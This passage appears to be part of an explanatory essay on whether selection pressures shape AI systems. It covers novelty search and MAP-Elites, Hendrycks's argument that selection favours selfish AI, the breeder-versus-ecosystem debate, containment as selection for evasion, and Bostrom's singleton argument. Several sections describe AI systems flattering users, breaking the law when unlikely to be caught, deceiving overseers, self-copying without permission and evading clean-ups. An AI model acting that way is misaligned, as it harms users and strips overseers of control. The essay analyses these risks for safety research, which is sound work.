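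Tests can also evolve alongside the programs, earning points when they expose weaknesses. Ideally, the tests keep getting harder as the programs improve, but Lehman and Stanley report that such contests often settle at a mediocre level or cycle through the same strategies. One side may also become so much better than the other that neither gets useful feedback. For instance, if every program fails every test, all have the same score and selection cannot favor the better ones.

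### Selecting for novelty

Selection can fail to reach a goal even if nothing exploits the score, because programs on the way to the goal may score badly. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the goal during selection and scores each program by how much its behaviour differs from what has already evolved. Stanley got the idea while breeding pictures on a website by picking the ones he liked. He noticed that the eyes of an alien face had begun to look like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car, which he hadn't been trying to make.

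A common measure of novelty is the average distance from a program's behaviour to the k most similar behaviours on record:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_k).

For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be where it stops. If the three nearest stopping places on record are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the robot's novelty score is 2. As robots fill one part of the maze, stopping there scores lower, and selection begins to favour robots that stop elsewhere.

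Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary selection on neural networks that steered simulated robots through a maze. Ordinary selection scored a robot by how close it came to the goal. The maze had a dead end near the goal, so robots that drove into it scored better than robots that had started on the longer route round. Populations tended to get stuck there. Novelty search gave no points for closeness to the goal, but it produced robots that reached the goal after significantly fewer trials. In a second experiment, it produced controllers that made a simulated two-legged robot walk significantly further than controllers selected for distance did.

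This is good evidence that scoring progress directly can be worse than ignoring it, but direct scoring was likely to do badly in this maze. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search doesn't solve every problem. It also needs a designer to decide which differences in behaviour count. If a robot's behaviour is defined as the square where it stops on a 100 by 100 grid, there are 10,000 possible behaviours. If it is defined as the robot's position at ten separate moments, there are up to 10^40, and a population could keep finding new routes almost indefinitely without reaching the goal. Lehman and Stanley's maze result held when they used more detailed descriptions of behaviour, but Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, say that novelty search works poorly when the number of possible behaviours is very large.

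Novelty search doesn't distinguish useful behaviour from exploits either. It rewards a creature for falling over in a new way as much as for walking in a new way. Falling faster doesn't raise the creature's novelty score, but someone still has to recognise which results are worth keeping.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Mouret and Clune combine variety with performance in MAP-Elites, the method that AlphaEvolve uses to preserve different kinds of program. The designer chooses a score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell that can hold one robot. The method then works as follows:

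1. It generates some random robots, measures their features and scores, and keeps the best robot in each cell.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the robot there.
3. It measures the new robot and finds the cell that matches its features.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a robot with a lower score, the new robot takes the place.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the designer stops it.

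In MAP-Elites, every robot that holds a cell is equally likely to be the next parent, whatever its score. If Sims had sorted his creatures by height this way, those that fell over might have filled the tall cells without displacing shorter creatures. But MAP-Elites wouldn't have corrected the score, so falling would still have won in any cell where it was the fastest way to move.

A robot's descendants can also move into other cells. Mouret and Clune report that this helps the search, because a solution for one cell sometimes comes from a robot in a distant one. In one experiment they cite, MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches did. However, they describe their results as preliminary and say they planned to repeat all the experiments.

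Lehman and colleagues describe how Antoine Cully, Clune, Mouret and others used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The team searched for the fastest gait for each combination of the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They expected to find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but a simulated robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a valid solution for a robot that might lose the use of its feet, though it would have been an exploit if the team had wanted the robot to walk on its feet.

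The main drawback is the number of cells. Six features with ten intervals each give a million cells, some of which may be impossible to fill. At one simulation per second, a million tests would take about 12 days. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce and test 80 agents on SWE-bench Verified, so at that rate a million agents would take about 480 years. When agents take this long to test, a designer can use only a few broad categories and has to decide in advance which differences between agents are worth preserving.

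## Whether AI systems are under natural selection, and whether it makes them selfish

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the score, or at least the rules of the world in which programs copied themselves. Nobody chooses either for AI systems as a whole. Companies decide which models to release, users decide which to run, and programmers decide which to adapt. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may come to dominate this process, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

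### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to be selfish. Lions know nothing about genes, but males often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs therefore wouldn't last long.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New systems resemble earlier ones because developers modify existing models, reuse their designs and training data, and imitate rivals. Some systems spread more than others because they are more accurate or efficient. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage by making it hard to avoid, but people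 still left it for browsers that worked better. Microsoft's later browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

These conditions are easy to meet, but they don't determine which traits will spread. That depends on what gets a system copied or kept in use. According to Hendrycks, people may copy a system because it is useful or because it only appears useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. A company is also more likely to keep a system it has built into its daily work, because switching it off is inconvenient. A system that gains money or influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it.

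He also imagines that some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. Agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they should generally do better. The size of their advantage depends on the risk of getting caught. If an agent gains 10 units when it breaks the law without getting caught and loses 90 when caught, breaking the law benefits it on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 10 per cent. An agent that estimates this chance well will rarely break the law, but it will still outperform one that never does.

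Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. People could read the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later systems learned from data in ways that their developers don't fully understand. This supports the claim that developers will give up a safety property for better performance, but it isn't evidence of selfishness, because a system can be hard to understand without doing anything to spread itself.

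Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly, since millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years would leave about 2.5 seconds for each. At its present pace, the Darwin Gödel Machine would produce and test only about 170,000 agents in that time. Faster computers would raise that number, but performance on many tasks takes time to test.

### Parameters, models and lineages

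Selection requires a population, and it isn't obvious what the members of an AI population are. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Although this resembles evolution, it usually involves no selection among rivals, because only one model is being trained and each version replaces the last. In the Price equation, the covariance term is zero because every version leaves exactly one successor, so all the change comes from the differences between each version and its successor.

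In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) treats training and selection between models separately. For training, heou considers a model with fixed weights and works out which situations it must tell apart to predict text as well as possible. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and in a certain context the next word is always "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A model that doesn't distinguish them can at best give each word a probability of one half, which adds one bit of error each time. If the context comes up once in a hundred predictions, the average extra error is 0.01 bits per prediction. The extra error is zero only if the model tells apart all the situations that its training texts distinguish.

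Dalla Riva then finds that competition between lineages of models also reduces this extra error, but only under the stated assumptions that models inherit traits from earlier ones, that they vary, and that selection acts on the differences. The experiments used very small language models and translations of three books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Dalla Riva presents these models as laboratory organisms for testing the theory, so the results don't show that commercial models meet the assumptions.

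One result does support Hendrycks's argument. A model can perform as well as possible on its training texts and still make avoidable errors after release, if its users' tasks depend on distinctions that those texts never required. Selection after release can therefore favour traits that training did not determine. In Dalla Riva's model, however, selection favours accurate prediction, and nothing in the mathematics makes selfishness an advantage.

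The lineages that matter for Hendrycks's argument are those of models that companies release, adapt and eventually drop. A model's fitness could mean the number of its copies that are running, which determines what kinds of system people deal with now, or the number of later models that developers base on it, which determines what future systems inherit. These numbers can differ, since developers might base their next ten models on one with few users and none on one that runs on a million servers.

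Selection can also act on something smaller than a model, such as its prompts or the code around it, even if the model never changes. DarwinX and the Darwin Gödel Machine selected among versions of the code around a fixed language model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) evolved prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researcher Eric Drexler doubts that whole AI systems are under selection. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes his view that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Drexler adds that many products now combine dozens of models, which start up for a task and stop when it is done, so there may be no lasting individual for selection to favour. His account describes laboratory work well, but after release, customers choose between whole products, and a company that withdraws an unpopular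 model withdraws all of it. Lineages of released models seem to meet Lewontin's conditions, at least loosely.

### From marginal to typical cases

Boudry and Friederich accept this much, but they point out that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They use a scale from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which ranges from marginal to typical (or "paradigmatic") cases of Darwinian evolution. Several features determine where a population belongs on it, and a population can be typical in one respect and marginal in another. Applied to AI models, the comparison looks roughly like this:

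| Feature | Typical Darwinian population | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| New variation | Mostly small changes made without foresight | Often large changes that engineers expect to help |
| Copying | Very accurate, with occasional inherited errors | Practically exact, with new versions different by design |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | Also from rival models and published research |
| Reasons for success | Mostly the individual's own traits | Also the owner's money and existing customers |
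| Decisions about what to copy | Nobody makes them | Companies and users make them |

Selection between model lineages is weaker when companies copy features from their rivals. If one company's model has a useful new feature and every other company adds it within months, the first lineage has little time to gain a larger share. The feature still spreads, so it may be a better candidate for a replicator than the model. Ideas evolve in a similar way, since people pick up what works from anyone, not only from their parents.

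Boudry and Friederich consider intelligent direction the most important of these features, especially in the choice of what to copy. A marginal case of natural selection can still be fast or harmful. In Lo and Zhao's model, directed changes made a population adapt much faster than selection alone did. But being marginal weakens the comparison with animals, because the evidence that selection makes animals selfish comes mainly from species whose reproduction nobody controlled.

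This is the basis of their main objection. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, which also covers the breeding of dogs and cattle. He then draws conclusions about selfishness from nature, where selection is unguided. He deliberately ignores the distinction between guided and unguided selection, on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Ignoring it is reasonable when predicting whether a population will change, but not when predicting which traits will spread.

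The objection seems to defeat any argument that goes straight from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. But Hendrycks also gives more specific reasons, such as the advantage of appearing useful or being hard to switch off. These don't depend on a comparison with lions, so they need a separate answer.

### Hamilton's rule and identical copies

Selection doesn't always favour selfishness in nature. Vampire bats give blood to hungry members of their group, and worker ants feed a colony without having offspring of their own. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping relatives even though it reduces the helper's own reproduction. His rule can be derived from the Price equation.

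Suppose that the members of a population interact in pairs. Let z_i be 1 if system i helps its partner and 0 if it doesn't, and let y_i be the same number for the partner. Helping costs the helper c copies and gives the partner b copies, so system i leaves

w_i = w_0 − c z_i + b y_i

copies, where w_0 is the number it would leave without any helping. If copying is exact, the share of helpers changes by

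Cov(w, z)/w̄ = (rb − c) Var(z)/w̄, where r = Cov(y, z)/Var(z).

Helpers therefore become more common when rb > c. Here r, called relatedness, is how much more likely a helper is than a non-helper to have a helper as its partner. It is zero when pairs form at random. If each system meets an exact copy of itself 40 per cent of the time and a random member of the population otherwise, r is 0.4. Helping then spreads if the partner gains more than 2.5 copies for each copy the helper forgoes.

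If systems always meet exact copies of themselves, r is 1, and selection favours any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. A copy might delete itself to free memory if the other copies could then make up for the loss. This is why the robot clones pushed the large tokens while the unrelated robots didn't. But if all the systems in a population are identical, Var(z) is zero and selection has no effect. If a new variant appears that accepts help without giving any, it can spread unless the helpers interact mostly with other helpers.

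Relatedness also depends on which trait is evolving. Two agents may run the same model with different prompts. If the prompt determines whether an agent helps, sharing a model doesn't make them related for that trait, and only agents with the same prompt have reason to expect help from each other.

Hendrycks doubts that any of this would protect people. Saving a human doesn't preserve copies of an AI system, so r between the two is about zero. He misstates the rule by requiring the cost-to-benefit ratio to exceed relatedness, when it has to be smaller. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because when r is zero the rule never favours help that has a cost to the helper. He adds that kinship could make matters worse, since AI systems would have more reason to favour one another than to favour people. He expects selection between groups to have a similar effect. Chimpanzees cooperate within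 their troop and attack outsiders, and a group of AI systems would do better without people unless the people contributed something.

He also considers whether more intelligent systems might become more moral by themselves. This would protect people only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and the systems acted on them. Even if each assumption independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be only about a 50 per cent chance that all three were true.

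### Reciprocity

Hamilton's rule covers help that lowers the helper's own number of copies. Helping can also pay for itself if the other side returns the favour. Suppose that two parties help each other in every round, each at a cost c and with a benefit b to the other, and that after any refusal all help stops. The chance of another round is δ. A party that keeps helping can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − δ), while one that takes the help and gives nothing gets b once. Helping is better when

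δb > c,

which has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

When an AI system deals with a person, c is what the system gives up by helping and b is what the person can do for it in return. Hendrycks expects b to shrink as AI systems become better than people at everything. Once b is less than c, helping isn't worthwhile for the system at any value of δ. He writes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them.

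However, b also depends on what people control. If people own the computers and decide which systems run, they can offer any system something valuable, however slowly people think. Reciprocity fails only if people are less capable and have also lost this control. So the failure of reciprocity can't explain how people lose control in the first place.

If one of many exact copies of a model deceives a customer, other customers have good reason to distrust all of them. Bad behaviour therefore harms the whole lineage more than it would harm one dishonest person. This effect disappears if people can't tell which model they are dealing with, because a dishonest variant can then benefit from an honest one's reputation.

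### What breeders select for

Boudry and Friederich argue that domestication can make animals the opposite of selfish. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing. Dog populations bred this way meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Animals are usually considered domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats meet this test only partly, because most choose their own mates. AI systems have so far met it more fully, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw.

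Domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, because their traits depend on what the breeders want. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich expect most developers to want obedient systems and to weed out those that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

But breeders can select only for what they notice. Boudry himself writes that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AI systems "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". A sycophantic system appears useful without being useful, which is one of the traits on Hendrycks's list. Domestication can therefore favour a trait that helps a system spread but harms its users, even while people control every copy.

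A system might also behave well only because it recognises that people are selecting for good behaviour. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already have selfish motives to hide, so using deception to explain how systems become selfish would be circular. They add that in a truly Darwinian version of this scenario, deception would have to build up over many generations without designers responding effectively.

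The charge of circularity is too strong, because deceptive behaviour can evolve without any motive. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in his test environment and quickly elsewhere, though they had nothing resembling a selfish goal at the start. The example also partly supports Boudry and Friederich, because passing the test helped the organisms only because they could copy themselves afterwards, while a model that can't copy itself depends on people to copy it.

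### A small formal model

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who warn of AI catastrophe to put their argument into a formal model. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, but the equation alone doesn't predict which traits will spread. A simple model can show where he and his critics disagree.

Suppose that an ordinary system leaves one copy in each round, on average. A self-serving system leaves 1 + g copies if nobody notices what it is doing. With probability p, people notice and withdraw it, so it leaves none. It spreads only if

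(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1, or p < g/(1 + g).

If self-serving behaviour brings a system 25 per cent more copies, people need to catch it more than 20 per cent of the time to keep it from spreading. If they catch it 30 per cent of the time, the number of self-serving systems shrinks by an eighth each round relative to ordinary systems. If they catch it only 10 per cent of the time, that number grows by an eighth each round relative to ordinary systems, and a self-serving variant that starts as one system in a thousand makes up half the population after about 59 rounds.

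Boudry and Friederich in effect expect p to stay high, while Hendrycks expects competition to increase g and intelligence to reduce p. Neither side has measured p or g. The model also makes two assumptions that favor the breeders, that a company always withdraws a system it catches, even a profitable one, and that p stays fixed. If some self-serving systems are harder to notice than others and their copies inherit this, those systems will leave the most copies, and the average p will fall.

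Who does the selecting also matters. Boudry and Friederich illustrated human control by noting that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself. But if AI systems ran the research that produces new ones, people would have less influence over how the next systems behave, as Hendrycks points out. Even if people still decided what to release, a system that led the research could influence which variants they had to choose from.

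Boudry and Friederich would reply that AI systems that plan their own successors aren't under blind selection either. This is true, but the outcome then depends on the criteria those systems apply. The example of docile dogs is no longer reassuring, because it depended on people doing the breeding.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems copy themselves without human control and fitness is implicit. Boudry notes that this is close to his and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral systems. He adds that, unlike Hendrycks, the three don't claim that AI is already evolving in a fully Darwinian way, though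 they think it is getting close.

They see a danger even in the breeder scenario. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for the size of its stalks, and neither trait helps them escape control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes the expected result as systems that become both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. In terms of the Price equation, the ability to evade control would be an unscored trait that spreads because it is correlated with a scored one.

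Boudry replies, in a PNAS commentary and a longer essay, that more intelligence doesn't bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program only chooses moves on a board. Agents that write software and operate computers have skills that would also help them evade control. But Boudry is right to separate the ability to escape from the tendency to do so. Selection for intelligence can easily increase the ability, but an increased tendency needs some further reason, such as evasive systems leaving more copies.

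The two sides also disagree about how to describe a market where many parties do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so hobbyists, companies and criminals all influence which variants spread. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than farming. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for holding users' attention or getting past filters, and an attacker may select for the ability to do damage.

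Boudry compares this to the history of crops and dogs, which thousands of breeders shaped without a central plan. Dogs evolved in many directions because their breeders wanted different things, so having many selectors should make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. This is a good reply to the claim that selection will push every system the same way, but it is less helpful against the danger from particular systems, since a few breeders who want a harmful trait may be enough to produce it. Boudry accepts that such systems could do serious harm, but he attributes it to human intentions, as with cigarettes that companies designed to be addictive.

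### Why imperfect containment can backfire

If self-copying systems escaped, attempts to remove them would be a form of selection. Müller and his co-authors compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. They conclude that any imperfect control will select for the ability to evade it.

For example, suppose a million programs are spreading without permission and one of them is a resistant variant. Each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary programs but only half of the resistant ones, and the survivors multiply back to a million before the next clean-up. The single resistant program has an even chance of surviving the first clean-up. If it does, its variant makes up about one program in 10,000. Every later clean-up multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary programs by 50, so after the fourth clean-up the variant makes up about 93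 per cent of the programs.

A weaker clean-up that deleted 10 per cent of ordinary programs and 5 per cent of resistant ones would raise the ratio of resistant to ordinary programs by less than 6 per cent each time. So stronger containment selects more strongly for resistance, as long as some programs survive. But it also leaves fewer programs in which new resistant variants can arise, and if there is only one resistant program, it deletes that program half the time. Repeating the clean-up before the survivors can multiply would also help. The comparison with antibiotics therefore doesn't imply that partial containment is useless. The comparison also holds only if resistance varies between programs and copies inherit it.

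Boudry accepts the comparison and supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, though he suspects someone will eventually release them, by accident or on purpose. He expects this to lead to a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Well-behaved AI systems would help to hunt down the feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

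Neither example is very reassuring. Programmers write most new computer viruses, so decades of antivirus work is weak evidence about programs that evolve by themselves. Parasites usually need living hosts, whereas a self-copying program needs computers and electricity. According to the institute's announcement, AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently could eventually take resources that people need to survive. It wouldn't have to be very intelligent, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. But Boudry has a good reason to doubt a sudden catastrophe, because defenders would have to fail everywhere before they could respond.

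### The reply and Boudry's answer

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also argue, in *Reply to Boudry*, that developers can test what a complex system does but often can't work out why it does it, so they may miss rare, disastrous failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and they have to start again if a new version behaves differently.

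Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, selecting dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but a breeder's mistake affected one litter, while a company may run the same flawed model on thousands of computers at once.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that a system that deceives people gains leverage over them and could use it to obtain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inherited variation. Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate text by people who do. He adds that a model has no stake in whether it fools anyone, since its future copying doesn't depend on it. This claim is hard to reconcile with his remark about sycophancy, because if users prefer a model that flatters them, its developer has a reason to keep it in service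 and to make the next one similar.

Müller and colleagues cite recent tests in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers without explicit instructions or permission, though they say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The tests show an ability that the ecosystem scenario requires, but they aren't evidence of heritable variation over generations. If a system copies its own weights exactly, as computers normally do, it produces more copies of one variant.

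The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want regulation now because experts disagree and the worst outcome is the collapse of human society. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. Fear of nuclear power, for instance, led to more deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. But he accepts that a risk of irreversible catastrophe may justify precaution, and both sides support a ban on releasing self-copying agents.

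### Turning the distinction into thresholds

A regulator would still need to know when a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking any deployed system for five properties:

1. It can create new copies or instances of itself without human involvement.
2. Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and can pass to later versions.
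3. It has some way to produce variation, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
4. Something favours some variants over others, such as benchmarks, profits or success at avoiding detection.
5. It has access to an environment such as the internet, cloud computers or robots.

Their example of why this matters is Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent improve its own prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. Such an agent has the second and third properties. But unless it produces competing copies, its improvement is more like learning than evolution.

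Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which would show where each version's prompts, memories and model parts came from. Before release, a developer would have to ensure that the agent couldn't obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, that people could revoke any variant, and that shutdown still worked under unfamiliar conditions. Lineage records would also let researchers measure which traits descendants inherit and which variants spread.

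Despite the title, the proposal contains rules and categories but no numerical threshold. An obvious candidate is R, the average number of further copies that each unsupervised copy makes before someone deletes it. If R is 0.8, a line started by one escaped program averages five programs in total, including the first, before it dies out. If R is above 1, the population can keep growing, but it may still die out early by chance. With R at 1.1 and copies made at random, a line started by one program dies out about 82 per cent of the time.

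R alone wouldn't be enough, because a growing population of exact copies doesn't evolve. A regulator would also have to know how often copying introduces heritable changes that affect R. Both quantities are difficult to measure safely. Releasing programs to count their copies would risk the outcome the threshold is meant to prevent, and a sealed test may give the wrong values if the programs behave differently outside it.

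## Whether selection could be stopped or steered in the long-term future

Rana and Singh want people to keep control over which AI systems get copied. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers a much longer period, when the competitors may include digital copies of people as well as AI systems. He argues that competition could gradually eliminate everything people value, even without a sudden catastrophe. He doesn't predict this, but he thinks that if evolution leads there by default, only a singleton could prevent it. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

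### Two ways to lose what people value

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploading, a hypothetical technology that scans a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Once engineers can separate a mind into modules, an upload can rent a better module for arithmetic, then one for language, and eventually one that decides what to do with its life. Uploads that do everything themselves are less efficient and lose out to those that rent. The result could be a rich and complicated economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom worries that nobody would then benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological people, since he thinks a mind on silicon could matter just as much.

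He admits that minds like ours might be the most efficient way to group abilities, for instance if a mathematics module works well only with a language module built to match it. But human minds evolved under limits that software doesn't have, so he sees no strong reason to expect this.

In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but do dull, repetitive work without a break. Humour, love, games and art were useful to our ancestors, or at least came from traits that were, but they may be a waste of time for an upload whose rivals never stop working.

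Present conditions are a poor guide to the long-term future. Most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and wealth has long grown faster than population. But uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Suppose their numbers double every week, the economy doubles every year, and average income starts at a thousand times what an upload needs to keep running. Income would fall to subsistence in just over ten weeks, leaving nobody with anything to spare for leisure.

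One reason for hope is that selection may favor apparently useless activities that people and animals use to show off. A peacock's tail is hard to fake because only a healthy bird can grow one, and a talent for jokes or music may work in a similar way. Bostrom replies that much display serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need, and that some of it is worthless, such as the public destruction of wealth. He also expects advanced agents to prove their qualities by letting an auditor inspect them. This last point seems the strongest, because inspection would use fewer resources than display even if display still worked.

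Evolution has already produced consciousness, language and reason, which is another reason for hope, but this record can't show that success was likely. Even if life died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it started, everyone able to look back on their history would live on one of the remaining planets and see a record of success.

### The argument, premise by premise

Bostrom calls agents eudaemonic if they are conscious and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake. Fitness-maximisers put all their effort into gaining resources and copying themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows.

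1. Some agents are or will become fitness-maximisers, and their copies inherit this.
2. Eudaemonic living uses up resources that a maximiser would put into growth, so it lowers fitness.
3. Therefore, unless something changes the fitness function, maximisers will control a growing share of resources.
4. A group that changes the fitness function only for its own members will lose ground to groups that don't.
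5. Therefore only a singleton can keep eudaemonic agents from becoming marginal or extinct.

Like the corrected argument for selection, this argument has two conclusions, a weaker one about shares and a stronger one about replacement. The number of eudaemonic agents might not fall even as their share of the world's wealth shrank toward zero. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because maximisers would have used up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

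The first premise is hard to deny, since at least some people alive today would probably make as many copies of themselves as they could. The second is more doubtful, because Bostrom's own list of worthwhile activities includes friendship and scientific discovery, which can make people more productive. His argument needs only some valuable part of life to use more resources than it brings in, but how much is lost depends on how large that difference is.

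### How much a small cost matters

Suppose that eudaemonic agents spend a fraction s of their income on worthwhile things and reinvest the rest, while maximisers reinvest everything. If the maximisers' resources grow at a rate g, those of the eudaemonic agents grow at (1 − s)g. By the time the maximisers have multiplied their resources by K, the eudaemonic agents have multiplied theirs by K^(1−s). The ratio of eudaemonic to maximiser resources has therefore changed by a factor of

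K^(1−s) / K = K^(−s).

The result depends on the total amount of growth, not on how long the growth takes. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, mentions more than 10^20 visible star systems. If each side starts with one star system and K is 10^20, the outcomes are:

| Share of income spent (s) | Final ratio of eudaemonic to maximiser resources | Eudaemonic share of the total |
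|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63 | 39% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50% | 10^−10 | one part in ten billion |

Agents who spend one per cent lose a limited part of their share of the star systems, while agents who spend ten per cent lose nearly all of it but still end up with 10^18 star systems. Someone who wants a great many good lives to exist might find that acceptable, but someone who cares about how much of the universe goes to waste wouldn't.

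The calculation ends when there are no more unclaimed resources to find. If owners then keep what they have, the shares stop changing. If resources continue to change hands, even a one per cent disadvantage can eventually eliminate the eudaemonic agents, just as a slightly slower program disappears from a full store. Whether ownership becomes secure may therefore matter more than the exact size of the disadvantage.

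### Competing first and spending later

The model also assumes that eudaemonic agents spend resources on what they value while there is still more to claim. They could instead reinvest everything until nothing is left to claim, and only then start spending. Until then they would behave just like maximisers, so s would be zero and selection wouldn't favour either kind.

Carrying instructions for later would put a space probe at only a slight disadvantage. If the instructions slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be about five years late after travelling five billion light-years at close to the speed of light. A civilisation that launched ten years before its rival would still arrive first. The delay can't keep growing for ever, because the expansion of the universe puts very distant galaxies out of reach.

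Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give a more general reason to think this might work in *AGI and Lock-in*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that if such systems can gain resources equally well whatever their final goals, the tendency for some values to outcompete others would mostly disappear.

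This is the best objection to Bostrom's second premise, but it holds only if the agents' values survive the whole race and the race ends. If owners always need all their resources for defence, they can never use them for anything else. Waiting also suits some values better than others. An agent that wants distant galaxies to contain happy people can wait a billion years, but a person who wants to enjoy music and friendship can't. If the agents doing the work are conscious, a billion years of drudgery is itself a large loss.

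### Whether local coordination would be enough

Bostrom argues that if one country rewarded eudaemonic living and its neighbours didn't, selection would act between countries. Those that aimed only at economic growth would overtake the others, and a country that foresaw this might abandon its policy before any rival overtook it.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He suggests that a world government might prevent this, as might strong coordination among many powers or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. If small communities can hold their territory against much stronger ones, they can ignore competitive pressure at home.

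Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to cover some of these alternatives. A stable alliance of leading powers would count, and so would a moral code that everyone shares, if it can enforce itself. His claim that only a singleton could control evolution is therefore less demanding than it sounds. Defensive advantage is still an alternative to a singleton, because it could keep many independent powers secure. But it protects only what each community already holds, so others could still claim everything else.

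Assadi shows how to turn such judgments into a probability. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance that no world government will arise, a 50 per cent chance that strong coordination will also fail in that case, and a 60 per cent chance that defenders will have no strong advantage if both are missing. The chance that all three are missing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least 15 per cent. The numbers are only an illustration, but ruling out such a future takes a lot of confidence about at least one of the three.

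### Removing variation

If every agent had the same values and passed them on exactly, selection could not change those values. Bostrom considers accurate copying the easy part, and the earlier checksum example supports him. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve complicated values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

The proposal relies on storing whole minds. An institution could store the minds it trusts, start fresh copies of them whenever a hard case arises, and ask what they think. A constitution offers no such way to find out how its drafters would have handled a problem they never imagined. The institution would keep the stored minds in many places so that no local accident could destroy them all. To prevent computing errors, it could run each step on several machines and take the most common answer. The number of machines per step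 needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it.

A checksum can confirm that a file is unchanged, but an agent has to change to learn, and its values may change as it does. To limit this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting agents often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and letting several agents with different backgrounds vote on important decisions.

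Voting works well if the agents go wrong independently. Suppose each has a one per cent chance of drifting from the original values before a vote. The chance that at least six out of eleven have drifted is about 4 in 10 billion, so even a million votes would probably all be sound. But suppose that one time in 10,000 the agents all accept the same misleading argument. A million votes would then include about a hundred bad ones, however many agents took part.

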